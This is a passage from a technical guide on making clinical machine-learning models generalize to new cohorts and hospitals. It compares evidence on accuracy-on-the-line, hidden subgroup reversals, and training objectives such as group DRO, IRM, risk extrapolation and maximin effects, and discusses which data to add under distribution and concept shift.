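The models in the last row trained on 1,032 to 1,414 patients, and those in the row above on 99 to 481. Training on more patients from more trials did not improve performance on average. Random forests, which can capture interactions between predictors, failed on new trials in the same way, as did models for other definitions of a good outcome.

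The drop from 72% to 60% is overfitting, which a random split can reveal, but the further drop to 54% appears only when the model is tested on a different trial. The second drop may be slightly overstated, because Chekroud and colleagues used the same cross-validation to choose the best of 400 penalty settings and to estimate the 60%. Choosing the setting in an inner cross-validation loop would have avoided this.

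Still, the models had learned little that could transfer, because a balanced accuracy of 60% within a trial means the predictors were only weakly related to remission. The results would be different for a disease with a strong and stable sign.

The trials were unusually similar for separate cohorts. One company funded them all, and they used the same symptom scale and collected similar information. Chekroud and colleagues found little evidence that models transferred reliably, even between the most similar trials. They suggest that the trials may not have recorded important predictors, such as social circumstances, or that outcomes depend on how each trial recruits and treats its patients. Those procedures are the same for everyone in a trial, so a model trained on one trial can't learn their effect. This account would fit a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome better than a difference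 in the patients' measured characteristics.

### Accuracy on the line

These studies report how one type of model does on each new cohort, but a team also has to choose between candidate models. A common shortcut is to pick the one that does best on held-back cases from the training cohorts. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence for this approach. It compared many image models and found that those with higher accuracy on familiar data usually had higher accuracy on shifted data.

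The pattern is visible in a plot where each model is a point, with its accuracy on familiar data on one axis and its accuracy on the new population on the other. Researchers usually convert each accuracy to the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution falls, so 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The points then often lie close to a straight, upward-sloping line. For photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras, the pattern held across types of network, sizes of training set and lengths of training. It was weaker for tissue slides from different hospitals and for some artificial distortions of photographs.

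A line like this doesn't show whether accuracy on the new population is good enough, since every model may lose 20 points there and keep its rank. The pattern also doesn't always hold. For the income models in the earlier section, accuracy in California explained only 19% of the variation in accuracy in Puerto Rico.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that models with higher accuracy on the training population can even have lower accuracy on a new one when the training labels contain errors and the inputs contain many irrelevant features. A model has to use irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, and this can reduce accuracy more on a new population, where those features behave differently. They found that larger datasets did not solve the problem and could make it worse.

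### How an average can hide a reversal

Models with higher accuracy on familiar data may also have higher accuracy on a whole new cohort but lower accuracy on many of its patients. Suppose three models have accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90% on familiar data and the same accuracies on 70% of a new cohort. For the other 30% of patients, a shortcut gives the wrong answer, and the models' accuracies are 60%, 50% and 40%. Over the whole cohort, the accuracies are 74%, 74.5% and 75%. The third model is the best on both familiar data and the new cohort, but it is wrong about 60% of the patients in the smaller group.

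Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups without deciding in advance what the patients should have in common. Their method, OODSelect, trains many models and records which images in the new population each one classifies correctly. It then gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimize the correlation, across models, between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the selected images. A penalty keeps the number of selected images near a chosen target.

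In their example with the strongest reversal, they trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to decide whether an image showed any abnormality. The new population was a fifth collection of 71,433 images. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on the familiar data and accuracy on the new data was 0.86 for the full fifth collection and −0.60 for a selected subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total. Their table of repeated samples lists −0.46 at that size, −0.83 for 50,000 images and about zero for 60,000, so the share of the collection that shows a reversal depends on how strong a negative correlation one requires.

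If a correlation of −0.3 or lower counts as a reversal, the subset made up about half of a set of online comments, 25–40% of tissue slides from new hospitals, and 6% of the images in PACS, a benchmark of photos and drawings.

### Could the search have produced the reversal itself?

A search through tens of thousands of images might find a reversal by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models to select images, 20% to choose settings and the remaining 20% to measure the correlation. The reversal persisted in models that were not used in the search. It also persisted, though less strongly, when the test models came from different network families than the models used for selection.

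Random subsets of the X-rays kept a correlation of about 0.85 once they were reasonably large, so a smaller sample alone doesn't cause the reversal. Rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few extreme models, was also negative at 55,000 images. The selected images are not simply the hardest ones, because subsets of the most often misclassified images had a correlation close to zero when small (−0.44 at the lowest) and strongly positive when large.

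They also selected the images farthest from the training data, according to a separate image model. The correlation usually remained positive. This is direct evidence against using distance alone to find the patients for whom a better model does worse. It is also consistent with the argument that the relation between features and labels matters more than how unusual the inputs are.

The reversal didn't appear in vision-language models that classified the images without further training. Their correlations on the selected images ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of robustness, because those models may have seen all of the images during pretraining, or none of them.

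These controls make a chance result unlikely, but they don't identify the cause. A mislabelled image can produce a reversal, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. Labelling errors alone could hardly account for 77% of the X-rays, but they might explain part of the pattern or a smaller subset in another dataset.

A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost. Suppose the best model on familiar data scores 2 points lower than the weakest on the selected 77% of images and 20 points higher on the rest. Its overall accuracy is still about 3 points higher, but the correlation on the selected images could be strongly negative even though the loss there is only 2 points. The search can create a reversal by removing the images on which better models gain the most.

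According to patient records, 68% of the selected X-rays had a label for other pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of the full collection. The selected X-rays also differed in patients' sex and race and in the presence of medical devices, but none of these differences is large enough to identify the shortcut. The share of images without any abnormality was almost the same, so a change in prevalence doesn't explain the result.

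In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, states the finding more strongly, saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. A negative correlation makes that possible but doesn't show that the top model came last on a subset of that size.

Few hospitals could train 1,800 models to repeat the search. A team can instead compare its candidate models within known groups, such as patients with and without a chest tube, in each held-out cohort. This won't find an unexpected group, but it can show whether the model with the best average performance does worse than another candidate on a group the clinic needs it to serve.

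### Held-out cohorts that repeat the shortcut

A held-out cohort reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut works differently there. Suppose a version of Colored MNIST has three populations, in which colour agrees with the label in 90%, 80% and 70% of cases. A rule based on colour would average 80% accuracy, while a rule based on shape would have 75% in each population. Holding out each population in turn would favour the colour rule on average, and the team would discover its mistake only when the model was used on a population where colour agrees with the label in 10% of cases.

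*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested a similar problem with trained models. When the training data gained a cohort in which colour still usually indicated the right label, the worst accuracy remained far below the typical accuracy. The gap was much smaller when colour usually indicated the wrong label in the added cohort. The number of cohorts was the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the added cohort contained.

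Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many standard benchmarks have this flaw. In their view, the shortcuts also work in the test populations, so relying on them doesn't lower a model's score. This would explain why pooled training often does as well on these benchmarks as methods designed to avoid shortcuts (see "Choose a training objective"), even if shortcuts do harm elsewhere.

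The workshop paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a condition for a reliable test, which is that the shortcut's relation to the label must reverse in the test population or become weak enough compared with the noise. Models that rely more on the shortcut are then more accurate on familiar populations but less accurate on the new one, so the strong positive correlation between the two accuracies should disappear. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most of the widely used datasets they checked still had a positive correlation.

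A benchmark may lack a positive line because of labelling errors, as the work on noisy data shows, rather than because it tests for shortcuts. A positive line doesn't prove that a benchmark is harmless either, since OODSelect found reversals inside several benchmarks that had one. A benchmark on which shortcuts keep working may still be a fair sample of the hospitals where a model will be used. It can then measure average performance there, but it can't show that the model would still work if the shortcut changed.

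Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes this work's practical advice, including choosing datasets without a positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, and not averaging results over datasets. A team designing its own test can look for a cohort in which a feature the model may rely on has changed. For example, if the model may rely on whether an X-ray came from a portable machine, a hospital that uses portable machines for every patient is a better test than one that reserves them for the sickest. If no such hospital is available, the team may be able to use a change over time, such as a hospital replacing its machines, and test on data from the following months. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests looking for natural interventions like these, and gives a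 pandemic as an example.

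## Choose a training objective

A model that fails on a held-out cohort may need a different training objective, which is the quantity that training minimises. Many objectives amount to the highest risk over some set of populations, so training makes the worst case in that set as good as possible. The set may be a single population, the whole hull or a region beyond it. A larger set covers more possible targets, but the model usually does worse on a typical target.

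### Pooled training

Pooled training optimizes the model for the training mixture, so it suits a target population with roughly the same blend of patients. A team can optimize for a different mix of the cohorts by changing their weights. In the Dutch pool, for example, weighting the two hospitals equally would optimize the model for a population with half its patients from each.

Pooling also discards information. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes how the MNIST digits came from different writers working under different conditions. The dataset's creators then shuffled the digits, so nobody can tell which patterns held for every writer. Most of the objectives below need that kind of information, so they require a record of which cohort each case came from.

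### Importance-weighted training

If the team knows which population the model will serve, and only the distribution of inputs has shifted, it can train for that population directly with importance weighting. This method multiplies the loss on each training case by its density ratio and minimises the average, which is the estimate of the target population's risk described earlier.

Suppose 80% of the training patients are young, with a 5% risk of a complication, and 20% are old, with a 15% risk. A model that doesn't use age predicts 7% for everyone. If the target population is 40% young and 60% old, the density ratios are 0.5 for young patients and 3 for old ones, and training with these weights gives a prediction of 11%, the correct average for the target. A model that uses age would predict 5% for young patients and 15% for old ones with or without the weights.

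The weights therefore matter only when a model must lose accuracy on some patients to gain it on others. A large neural network may fit every training case perfectly, in which case any weighted average of the losses is zero. So weighting tends to have little effect on such networks unless regularisation limits how closely they fit the training data. Weighting also fails under concept shift and becomes very noisy when the effective sample size is small.

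### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Often a team expects the target to be a mixture of the training cohorts but doesn't know the weights. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the worst-cohort risk, and so protects the whole hull. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an algorithm that keeps a weight q_d for each cohort and alternates between two steps:

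1. Multiply each cohort's weight by exp(η × R_d(f)), where η is a step size, then rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
2. Adjust the model to reduce the loss weighted by q_1 to q_D.

With η = 1, two cohorts with equal weights and losses of 0.2 and 0.8 get new weights of 35% and 65%. A cohort keeps gaining weight until the model improves on it. Training takes less than 5% longer than pooled training. For convex losses, the expected gap between the model's worst-cohort loss and the lowest achievable one is at most proportional to 1/√T after T steps, so halving this bound takes four times as many steps.

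A network with zero loss on every training case already has zero loss on the worst cohort, so group DRO needs regularisation too. Sagawa and colleagues showed this on Waterbirds and two other datasets. CelebA contains photos of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair, which is rarer among the men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and words such as "never" are more common in pairs that contradict each other. The groups were combinations of label and misleading feature, such as waterbirds on land. Each cell gives the accuracy on the worst group, for pooled training and then for group DRO:

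| Regularisation | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large model weights | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | No benefit |
| Stopping training early | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, regularisation made pooled training worse for the rarest groups, because a model that can't fit every case fits poorly on those that contribute least to the average loss. Group DRO instead lowers average accuracy, by about 1 to 3 points compared with pooled training when both use early stopping.

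A model can still overfit small groups. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group (56 images) was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

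Giving every group the same total weight is simpler than group DRO and did nearly as well on the image datasets. On MultiNLI, however, its worst-group accuracy was only 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for pooled training and 77.7% for group DRO. When the loss is convex, some fixed set of group weights gives the same model as group DRO, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist.

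The populations that group DRO protects depend on how the team divides the data. In Colored MNIST, optimising for the worse of the two training cohorts left the model relying on colour. Dividing the images by colour and label instead gives four groups, and the target, where colour usually indicates the wrong label, is a mixture of the same four. A rule based on colour is always wrong in two of these groups, while a rule based on shape has an error rate of about 25% in each, so group DRO would favour shape. However, the team would have to suspect in advance that the model might rely on colour.

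Training for the worst-case group can also distort predicted risks. In the earlier example, the same finding means a 10% risk at one hospital and a 30% risk at the other. If every patient had this finding, a model trained using group DRO with cross-entropy, the usual loss for probabilities, would predict 30% for everyone, three times the true risk at the first hospital.

### Group DRO on the target's own inputs

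Group DRO may give extra weight to kinds of patients the target population doesn't include. Suppose the model's expected loss is high on one cohort only because most of its patients are over 80, and the target population has no patients over 80. Group DRO would still give that cohort extra weight.

A team with unlabelled target records can avoid this by using conditional group DRO, proposed in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The method keeps the target's input distribution fixed and considers every mixture of the cohorts' relations between input and label. If all the populations have the same input distribution, the method is identical to group DRO.

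In a simulation with two cohorts, conditional group DRO had a lower worst-case risk than group DRO and pooled training, regardless of each cohort's share of the data. This is weak evidence because the comparison used the same quantity that the method minimises. The method also applies the same mixing weights to every input, so it would not protect the hospital in the earlier example, whose two types of patient matched different training hospitals.

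### Risk extrapolation

Risk extrapolation protects a bounded region beyond the hull. One version minimises the worst case derived earlier for affine combinations with a limit on negative weights. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* also proposes a version called V-REx, which was simpler, more stable and more effective in its experiments. V-REx minimises

R_1(f) + ... + R_D(f) + β × (variance of the D risks).

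In Colored MNIST, the colour rule has risks of 0.1 and 0.2, which sum to 0.3 and have a variance of 0.0025. The shape rule has a risk of 0.25 in both cohorts, so the sum is 0.5 and the variance is zero. The colour rule therefore has the lower V-REx loss when β is below 80. A team that chose β by accuracy on the training cohorts would set it too low.

V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy on the target, against 17.1% for pooled training, but its settings were tuned on the target. Krueger and colleagues also built harder versions of the task, in which the mix of digits or colours differed between cohorts, and tried 340 random combinations of settings. In the examples they report, V-REx did better than random guessing with only 2% to 24% of the combinations.

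Aiming for equal risks can backfire when some cohorts have noisier outcomes than others. The method's guarantee for linear models also requires cohorts in which someone has set each input to three different values. A model with 50 inputs would need 150 interventions, and ordinary hospital data contain nothing like that.

### Features that look the same in every cohort

Other methods look for features with the same distribution in every cohort. DANN trains a second network to identify the cohort from the features, while the main network learns features that make it fail. CORAL is simpler and matches the features' means and covariances. Both reduce the spread in the distance-based bound, and they make sense if the cohorts differ only in ways that don't affect the label, such as how the images were processed.

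Training objectives that match feature distributions across populations can do harm when prevalence varies. Suppose 2% of patients are sick at one hospital and 20% at another. If the features have the same distribution at both, a model that uses only those features must flag the same share of patients at each. If it flags 11%, it is wrong about at least 9% of patients at each hospital. Whatever share it flags, the error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 18 percentage points, even if the original inputs identify every sick patient.

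### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead trains a model to use features whose relation to the label is the same in every cohort. It minimises the sum of the cohorts' risks, subject to the condition that a single predictor based on those features is optimal in every cohort.

This condition is hard to enforce, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They multiply the model's output by a number w and measure how the risk in each cohort changes as w moves away from 1. The practical version minimises

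sum over d of R_d(f) + λ × sum over d of (slope of R_d(w × f) at w = 1)².

If the slope is zero in every cohort, no cohort would benefit from a stronger or weaker version of the same prediction.

Colored MNIST shows how this works if each label, colour and shape is coded as +1 or −1 and the loss is squared error. The best multiple of a feature is the share of cases in which it agrees with the label minus the share in which it disagrees. For colour, this is 0.8 in one cohort and 0.6 in the other, so no multiple except zero, which predicts nothing, avoids the penalty in both. For shape, it is 0.5 in both, so 0.5 × shape has no penalty.

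IRM also allows for cohorts with different amounts of noise. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which an input X_1 causes the outcome Y, and Y causes another input X_2:

Y = X_1 + noise, X_2 = Y + noise.

The noise in Y has a variance of 10 in one training cohort and 20 in the other, while the noise in X_2 always has a variance of 1. The best linear predictor gives X_2 a coefficient of 0.91 in the first cohort and 0.95 in the second. Models trained on pooled data or with group DRO would rely on X_2, and would fail badly on a target where X_2 relates to Y differently. Predicting Y from X_1 alone gives a coefficient of 1 everywhere, so this model satisfies IRM's constraint. V-REx would penalise it, because its risk is 10 in the first cohort and 20 in the second.

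The cohorts must differ enough for the condition to rule anything out. If colour agreed with the label in 90% of cases in both cohorts, 0.8 × colour would have no penalty, and IRM would prefer it to shape because it has lower risk. For linear models, each cohort supplies one equation on the coefficients, so with 50 inputs and five cohorts, the set of possible solutions still has at least 45 dimensions. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the guarantee for linear IRM depends on how diverse the cohorts are and how the data arise.

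Unmeasured causes can also mislead IRM. Bellot and van der Schaar simulated data in which an unmeasured factor affected both an input and the outcome. The two inputs had true causal coefficients of 0 and 1. IRM estimated 0.75 and −0.76, and risk extrapolation estimated 0.14 and 0.62. Bellot and van der Schaar's method requires the slopes of the risk to be equal across cohorts but doesn't require them to be zero, since the unmeasured factor can contribute the same amount to each. The method estimated the coefficients as 0.01 and 0.95.

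### Maximin effects

The hull can also be one of regression coefficients. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*, consider cohorts that have the same input distribution but different linear relations between inputs and outcome. They measure a model by the variance it explains, which is the reduction in squared error compared with always predicting the average. For uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, a model with coefficients β explains

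V_d(β) = 2β·b_d − β·β

in a cohort whose true coefficients are b_d. The maximin effects are the coefficients that maximise the lowest explained variance over the cohorts.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the maximin solution is the point closest to zero in the convex hull of the cohorts' coefficients, using a distance that accounts for any correlation between inputs. Suppose the coefficients are (1, 2) in one cohort and (1, −1) in the other. The hull is the segment between them, on which the first coefficient is always 1. Pooling the cohorts equally gives the midpoint, (1, 0.5). The point closest to zero is (1, 0), so maximin drops the second input, whose effect changes sign between the cohorts.

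| Model | Explained variance, cohort (1, 2) | Explained variance, cohort (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, (1, 0.5) | 2.75 | −0.25 |
| Maximin, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

In the second cohort, the pooled model does worse than predicting the average. The maximin model explains a variance of 1 in both cohorts. It would explain the same amount on a target with coefficients (1, −10), far outside the hull, because it gives no weight to the input whose effect has changed.

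If the cohorts were equally noisy, group DRO with squared error would give (1, 0.5) here, since that point is equally far from both sets of coefficients. That model's excess error is 2.25 in each cohort, while the maximin model's is 4 in one and 1 in the other. Maximin is therefore the better choice if you mainly want to avoid doing worse than having no model, and group DRO is better if you mainly want to avoid large errors.

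The maximin answer is zero when the hull contains zero. Adding a third cohort with coefficients (−2, 0) creates this case, because weights of 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9 make the three sets of coefficients average to zero. For any model β, the same weighted average of β·b_d is also zero, so β·b_d is zero or negative in at least one cohort, and the explained variance there is negative unless β is zero. No linear model therefore beats predicting the average outcome in all three cohorts, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann treat as a warning that an ordinary regression may mislead.

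*Magging* (Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2018) gives a simple way to calculate the maximin effects. The method fits a regression to each cohort, then combines the regressions with non-negative weights that sum to one, chosen to make the squared predictions as small as possible. Conflicting effects cancel out, while a shared effect remains whatever the weights. In the example with two cohorts, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. Adding another cohort either leaves the maximin answer unchanged or moves it closer to zero, so one extreme cohort can't produce a large false effect, but it can erase a real one.

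### How the methods compare

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared pooled training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks. They tuned every method with equal care and tested on held-out cohorts. When they chose settings by accuracy on the training cohorts, pooled training averaged 67.0%, CORAL 67.2%, DANN 66.4%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. No method beat pooled training by more than one point on average, however they chose the settings.

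Even on Colored MNIST, IRM scored 51.8% and pooled training 52.0%, averaged over the held-out populations. When settings were chosen on the held-out population itself, IRM scored 70.2% and pooled training 58.5%. IRM could find better models, but there was no way to recognise them from the training cohorts. Krueger and colleagues later ran V-REx on four of the seven datasets, and its average score was within 0.1 points of that of pooled training.

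These results are old, and the datasets may not have tested the right kind of shift, as the previous section explained. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and described the gains of eight specialised methods over pooled training as marginal.

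That description fits sentiment analysis, where the best method reached 66.6% and pooled training 65.6%, but not motor fault diagnosis, where the figures were 78.2% and 69.9%. Rankings also changed between tasks. The best method for recognising actions in kitchen videos with sound came last on motors. However, three of the eight methods beat pooled training on average accuracy in all ten comparisons that used several training cohorts. One of the three, which uses the same kind of feature matching as DANN, beat pooled training by 0.5 to 4.1 points.

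The study didn't include group DRO, IRM or risk extrapolation, so it can't show which of them to use. The choice of method mattered less than access to target data. On the motors, a model trained on the target population reached 99.9%.

Worst-case methods need to be compared on worst-case performance as well as average accuracy. Fries and colleagues applied their worst-case version of principal component analysis to ecosystem data, dividing the world's regions into training and target regions in 20 ways. Compared with pooling, their method raised the lowest share of variance explained in any target region by a median of 16.6%, but lowered the average over the training regions by 7.5%.

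### A robust method that uses unlabelled target data

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from a method that adapts maximin effects to classification. The method trains a network on all the training data, then fits a simple classifier to each cohort using the network's features. These classifiers assign label probabilities to the target's records. The final model minimises the worst-case loss over mixtures of those probabilities and over small changes to the target's features, which guards against having too few target records.

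Kim and colleagues held out the rarest group of each dataset as the target. The table shows accuracy on that group:

| Method | Target data used in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | None | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| DANN | Unlabelled | 35.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Group DRO | None | 61.4% | 63.0% | 3.4% |
| New method | Unlabelled | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
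| Group DRO | Labelled | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the new method performed nearly as well as group DRO with labelled target data. On Colored MNIST, it still misclassified more than 92% of images. All three targets were groups absent from training, so whether the target lay inside the hull can't explain the difference. The method more likely failed on Colored MNIST because a digit's shape matches its label only 75% of the time, whereas a bird's appearance nearly always identifies it.

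The gains warrant some caution because Kim and colleagues tuned the methods on a few labelled target cases. Without these, the new method's scores fell to 83.3%, 76.0% and 4.9%. Each target group also has only one correct label. In Waterbirds, every target image shows a waterbird on land, so a model that always answered "waterbird" would score 100%. Tuning on target labels could therefore reward a model that favours that answer, and a team would need to check accuracy on the other groups too.

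Kim and colleagues also created their cohorts by drawing ten random sub-samples from one training set, each a fifth of its size. For Waterbirds, that is about 950 images each. A group that makes up 5% of the training images would make up between about 3.6% and 6.4% of nearly every sub-sample, so the cohorts were very similar. The results are therefore little evidence of how the method would handle hospitals that really differ.

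### Match the objective to the situation

A team should start with well-tuned pooled training, since none of these comparisons supports a specialised objective as the default. If the team has reason to believe that another objective's assumption holds, it should try that objective and compare the two on held-out cohorts.

| Situation | Objective | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The target has about the same blend of patients as the training data | Pooled training | It neglects small cohorts and may use unstable features |
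| The target is known, its inputs overlap with training, and only the inputs have shifted | Importance-weighted training | A few records carry most of the weight, or the model fits every case and the weights do nothing |
| The target is an unknown mixture of known groups | Group DRO with strong regularisation | The noisiest group dominates, or the groups don't separate the unstable feature |
| Unlabelled target records are available, and the relation to the label may be any mixture of the cohorts' relations | Conditional group DRO | The right mixture differs between kinds of patient |
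| The target differs as the cohorts do, but more strongly, and all are equally noisy | Risk extrapolation | Cohorts differ in noise, or the training data give no guide to the size of the penalty |
| Cohorts differ only in ways that don't affect the label, and prevalence is the same | Matching feature distributions | Prevalence differs, or the matched features are unstable ones |
| Many varied cohorts share one stable relation, perhaps with different noise | Invariant risk minimisation | The cohorts are too few or too similar, or an unmeasured cause affects the outcome |
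| Linear effects vary between cohorts, and the model must not do worse than predicting the average | Maximin effects | The answer collapses to zero |

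## Choose which data to add

Changing the training objective only affects how a model uses the cohorts a team already has. If the model still fails on a held-out cohort, the team can collect more records from a hospital already in the training data, or add a new hospital.

More records from a hospital already in the training data reduce estimation error, which comes from having a limited sample. Suppose patients with a certain finding have a 10% risk at the training hospital. The estimate of that risk has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 100 such patients and 1.5 with 400. If the risk at the target hospital is 30%, the extra patients make the estimate more precise, but it is still about 20 percentage points too low for the target hospital.

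A new cohort also reduces estimation error, but it can expose an unstable feature as well, and it can enlarge the hull unless it is a mixture of the existing cohorts. The Parkinson's study can't separate these effects because each added cohort also increased the number of participants.

### More images at the same angles

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of increasing only the amount of training data. They trained networks to tell birds from cats on upright images and images rotated by 60°, then tested them on images rotated by 30° to 150°. As the training set grew, the error fell for small rotations but stayed high for large ones, where adding data sometimes made it worse. The pattern was the same when they trained on sharp and slightly blurred images and tested on heavily blurred ones.

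Any mixture of the two training cohorts contains only upright images and images at 60°. The 30° and 150° populations are therefore both outside the hull, even though 30° lies between the two training angles. More data helped at small rotations probably because a network's output changes gradually with the angle, so what it learns at 0° and 60° carries over to nearby angles.

A second experiment used digits rotated to six angles from 0° to 75°, in steps of 15°. Zhang and colleagues held out one angle at a time and compared ten training methods. Most did well when the held-out angle was between 15° and 60°, and all did poorly at 0° and 75°. Those two angles had training data on only one side. Distance to the nearest training angle can't explain the difference, because it was 15° in every case. The result suggests adding a cohort so that the target population falls between training cohorts on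 the relevant scale, such as patient age.

More data from one source can reduce a model's error on another. Zhang and colleagues trained on photos from one public collection and tested on photos of the same categories from another, and the error fell steadily with more data. The error fell only slightly or not at all when they trained on two pairs of categories, such as frogs against horses and ships against trucks, and tested on a third pair.

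A team can draw the same kind of curve before paying for more records by training on a quarter, half and all of its data and measuring the error on a held-out cohort each time. If the error stops falling on that cohort but keeps falling on the training cohorts, more patients from the same hospitals are unlikely to help.

Altering or selecting existing data is cheaper than collecting more. Zhang and colleagues added randomly cropped and flipped copies of the training images, which raised the error when there were few images and lowered it when there were many, even at 135°. They also found that, with large training sets, training only on the images whose features differed most from one another gave a lower error than using every image. They attribute this to a wider hull, which is doubtful because a subset contains no image that the full set lacks, and choosing images at random also helped.

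### What makes a new cohort useful

Colored MNIST shows how much depends on what the new cohort contains. In the original task, colour agrees with the label in 90% and 80% of cases in the training cohorts but in only 10% in the target. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* reports accuracy on the target after adding a third cohort, in which colour agrees with the label in either 70% or 20% of cases:

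| Method | Original two cohorts | With the 70% cohort | With the 20% cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 26.5% | 16.3% | 52.6% |
| Group DRO | 26.0% | 36.4% | 71.4% |
| V-REx | 49.7% | 19.5% | 59.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 51.0% | 43.8% | 51.7% |

If the three cohorts are equally large, pooled training should favour the rule with the higher average accuracy. With the 70% cohort added, that rule is still colour. Adding the 20% cohort instead lowers colour's average accuracy to about 63%, below shape's 75%. The worst-cohort risk changes even more, because the colour rule is wrong in 80% of cases in the new cohort.

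The choices of objective and data depend on each other. Group DRO did no better than pooled training when both used the original cohorts, but it did almost 19 points better once one cohort reversed the bias.

The target is still outside the hull with the 20% cohort added, since no mixture of the three cohorts brings the agreement down to 10%, but it is much closer. Reaching it from the 90% and 20% cohorts takes weights of −1/7 and 8/7, compared with −7 and 8 for the original pair. A standard error of one percentage point on each cohort's risk now becomes about 1.2 points on the target, down from nearly 11.

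These figures are averages over three runs, and the experimenters chose the models using labelled target data. A team without target labels could train equally good models on the same cohorts but might not be able to identify them. When the experimenters chose models using the original training cohorts instead, pooled training and group DRO both scored 10%.

A hospital team won't know its unstable features this precisely. But it can ask each candidate hospital for a small labelled sample and check whether the features it suspects relate to the outcome the same way there as in the existing cohorts. With 100 patients, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so the team can detect a reversal but not a slight change. If two hospitals are otherwise similar, it is usually more useful to add the one where a suspected feature relates differently to the outcome.

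### A different cohort with the same relation

A new cohort can help even if no feature is unstable. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression on cohorts that share one relation between inputs and outcome but differ in how much each input varies. In the paper's theory, a cohort provides more information about an input's effect when it has more records, less noise and more variation in that input.

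Suppose a target hospital supplies 1,000 patients with two uncorrelated lab values. The first has a variance of 1, and the second hardly varies, with a variance of 0.01. If the noise variance is 1, the excess error from estimating each coefficient is roughly

(variance at the target) / (sum over hospitals of records × variance there).

This gives 1 / 1,000 = 0.001 for the first value and 0.01 / 10 = 0.001 for the second, a total of 0.002. Adding another 1,000 patients from the same hospital would halve the total to 0.001. But adding 1,000 patients from a hospital where both values have a variance of 1 would reduce it to about 0.0005, because the first term would be 1 / 2,000 and the second would be close to zero.

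Records from outside the target population can be more useful for training than records from within it. *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones* (González and Abu-Mostafa, 2015) showed that a mismatch between the two distributions can improve performance whatever function the model has to learn.

Wu and colleagues also prove that adding a second cohort can make the error fall at a faster rate as the data grow, not just by a constant factor. This happens only for certain combinations of how variation is spread over the inputs and how quickly each dataset grows. In their experiments with language models, combining target text with text from another source made the loss on the target fall faster than training on either alone. The theory assumes that the relation between inputs and labels is the same in both cohorts, which a team should check on labelled cases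 first.

### More data under concept shift

If the relation does change, more data can make a model worse. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn) derives exactly when this happens for ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Let b be the true coefficients in training and b_T those in the target, and suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1.

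With no data, the penalty keeps every coefficient at zero, so the model predicts the average outcome for everyone. Its error on the target, apart from noise, is b_T·b_T. With unlimited data, it learns b exactly, and its error is (b_T − b)·(b_T − b). The second error is smaller only if

b·b_T / b·b > 1/2.

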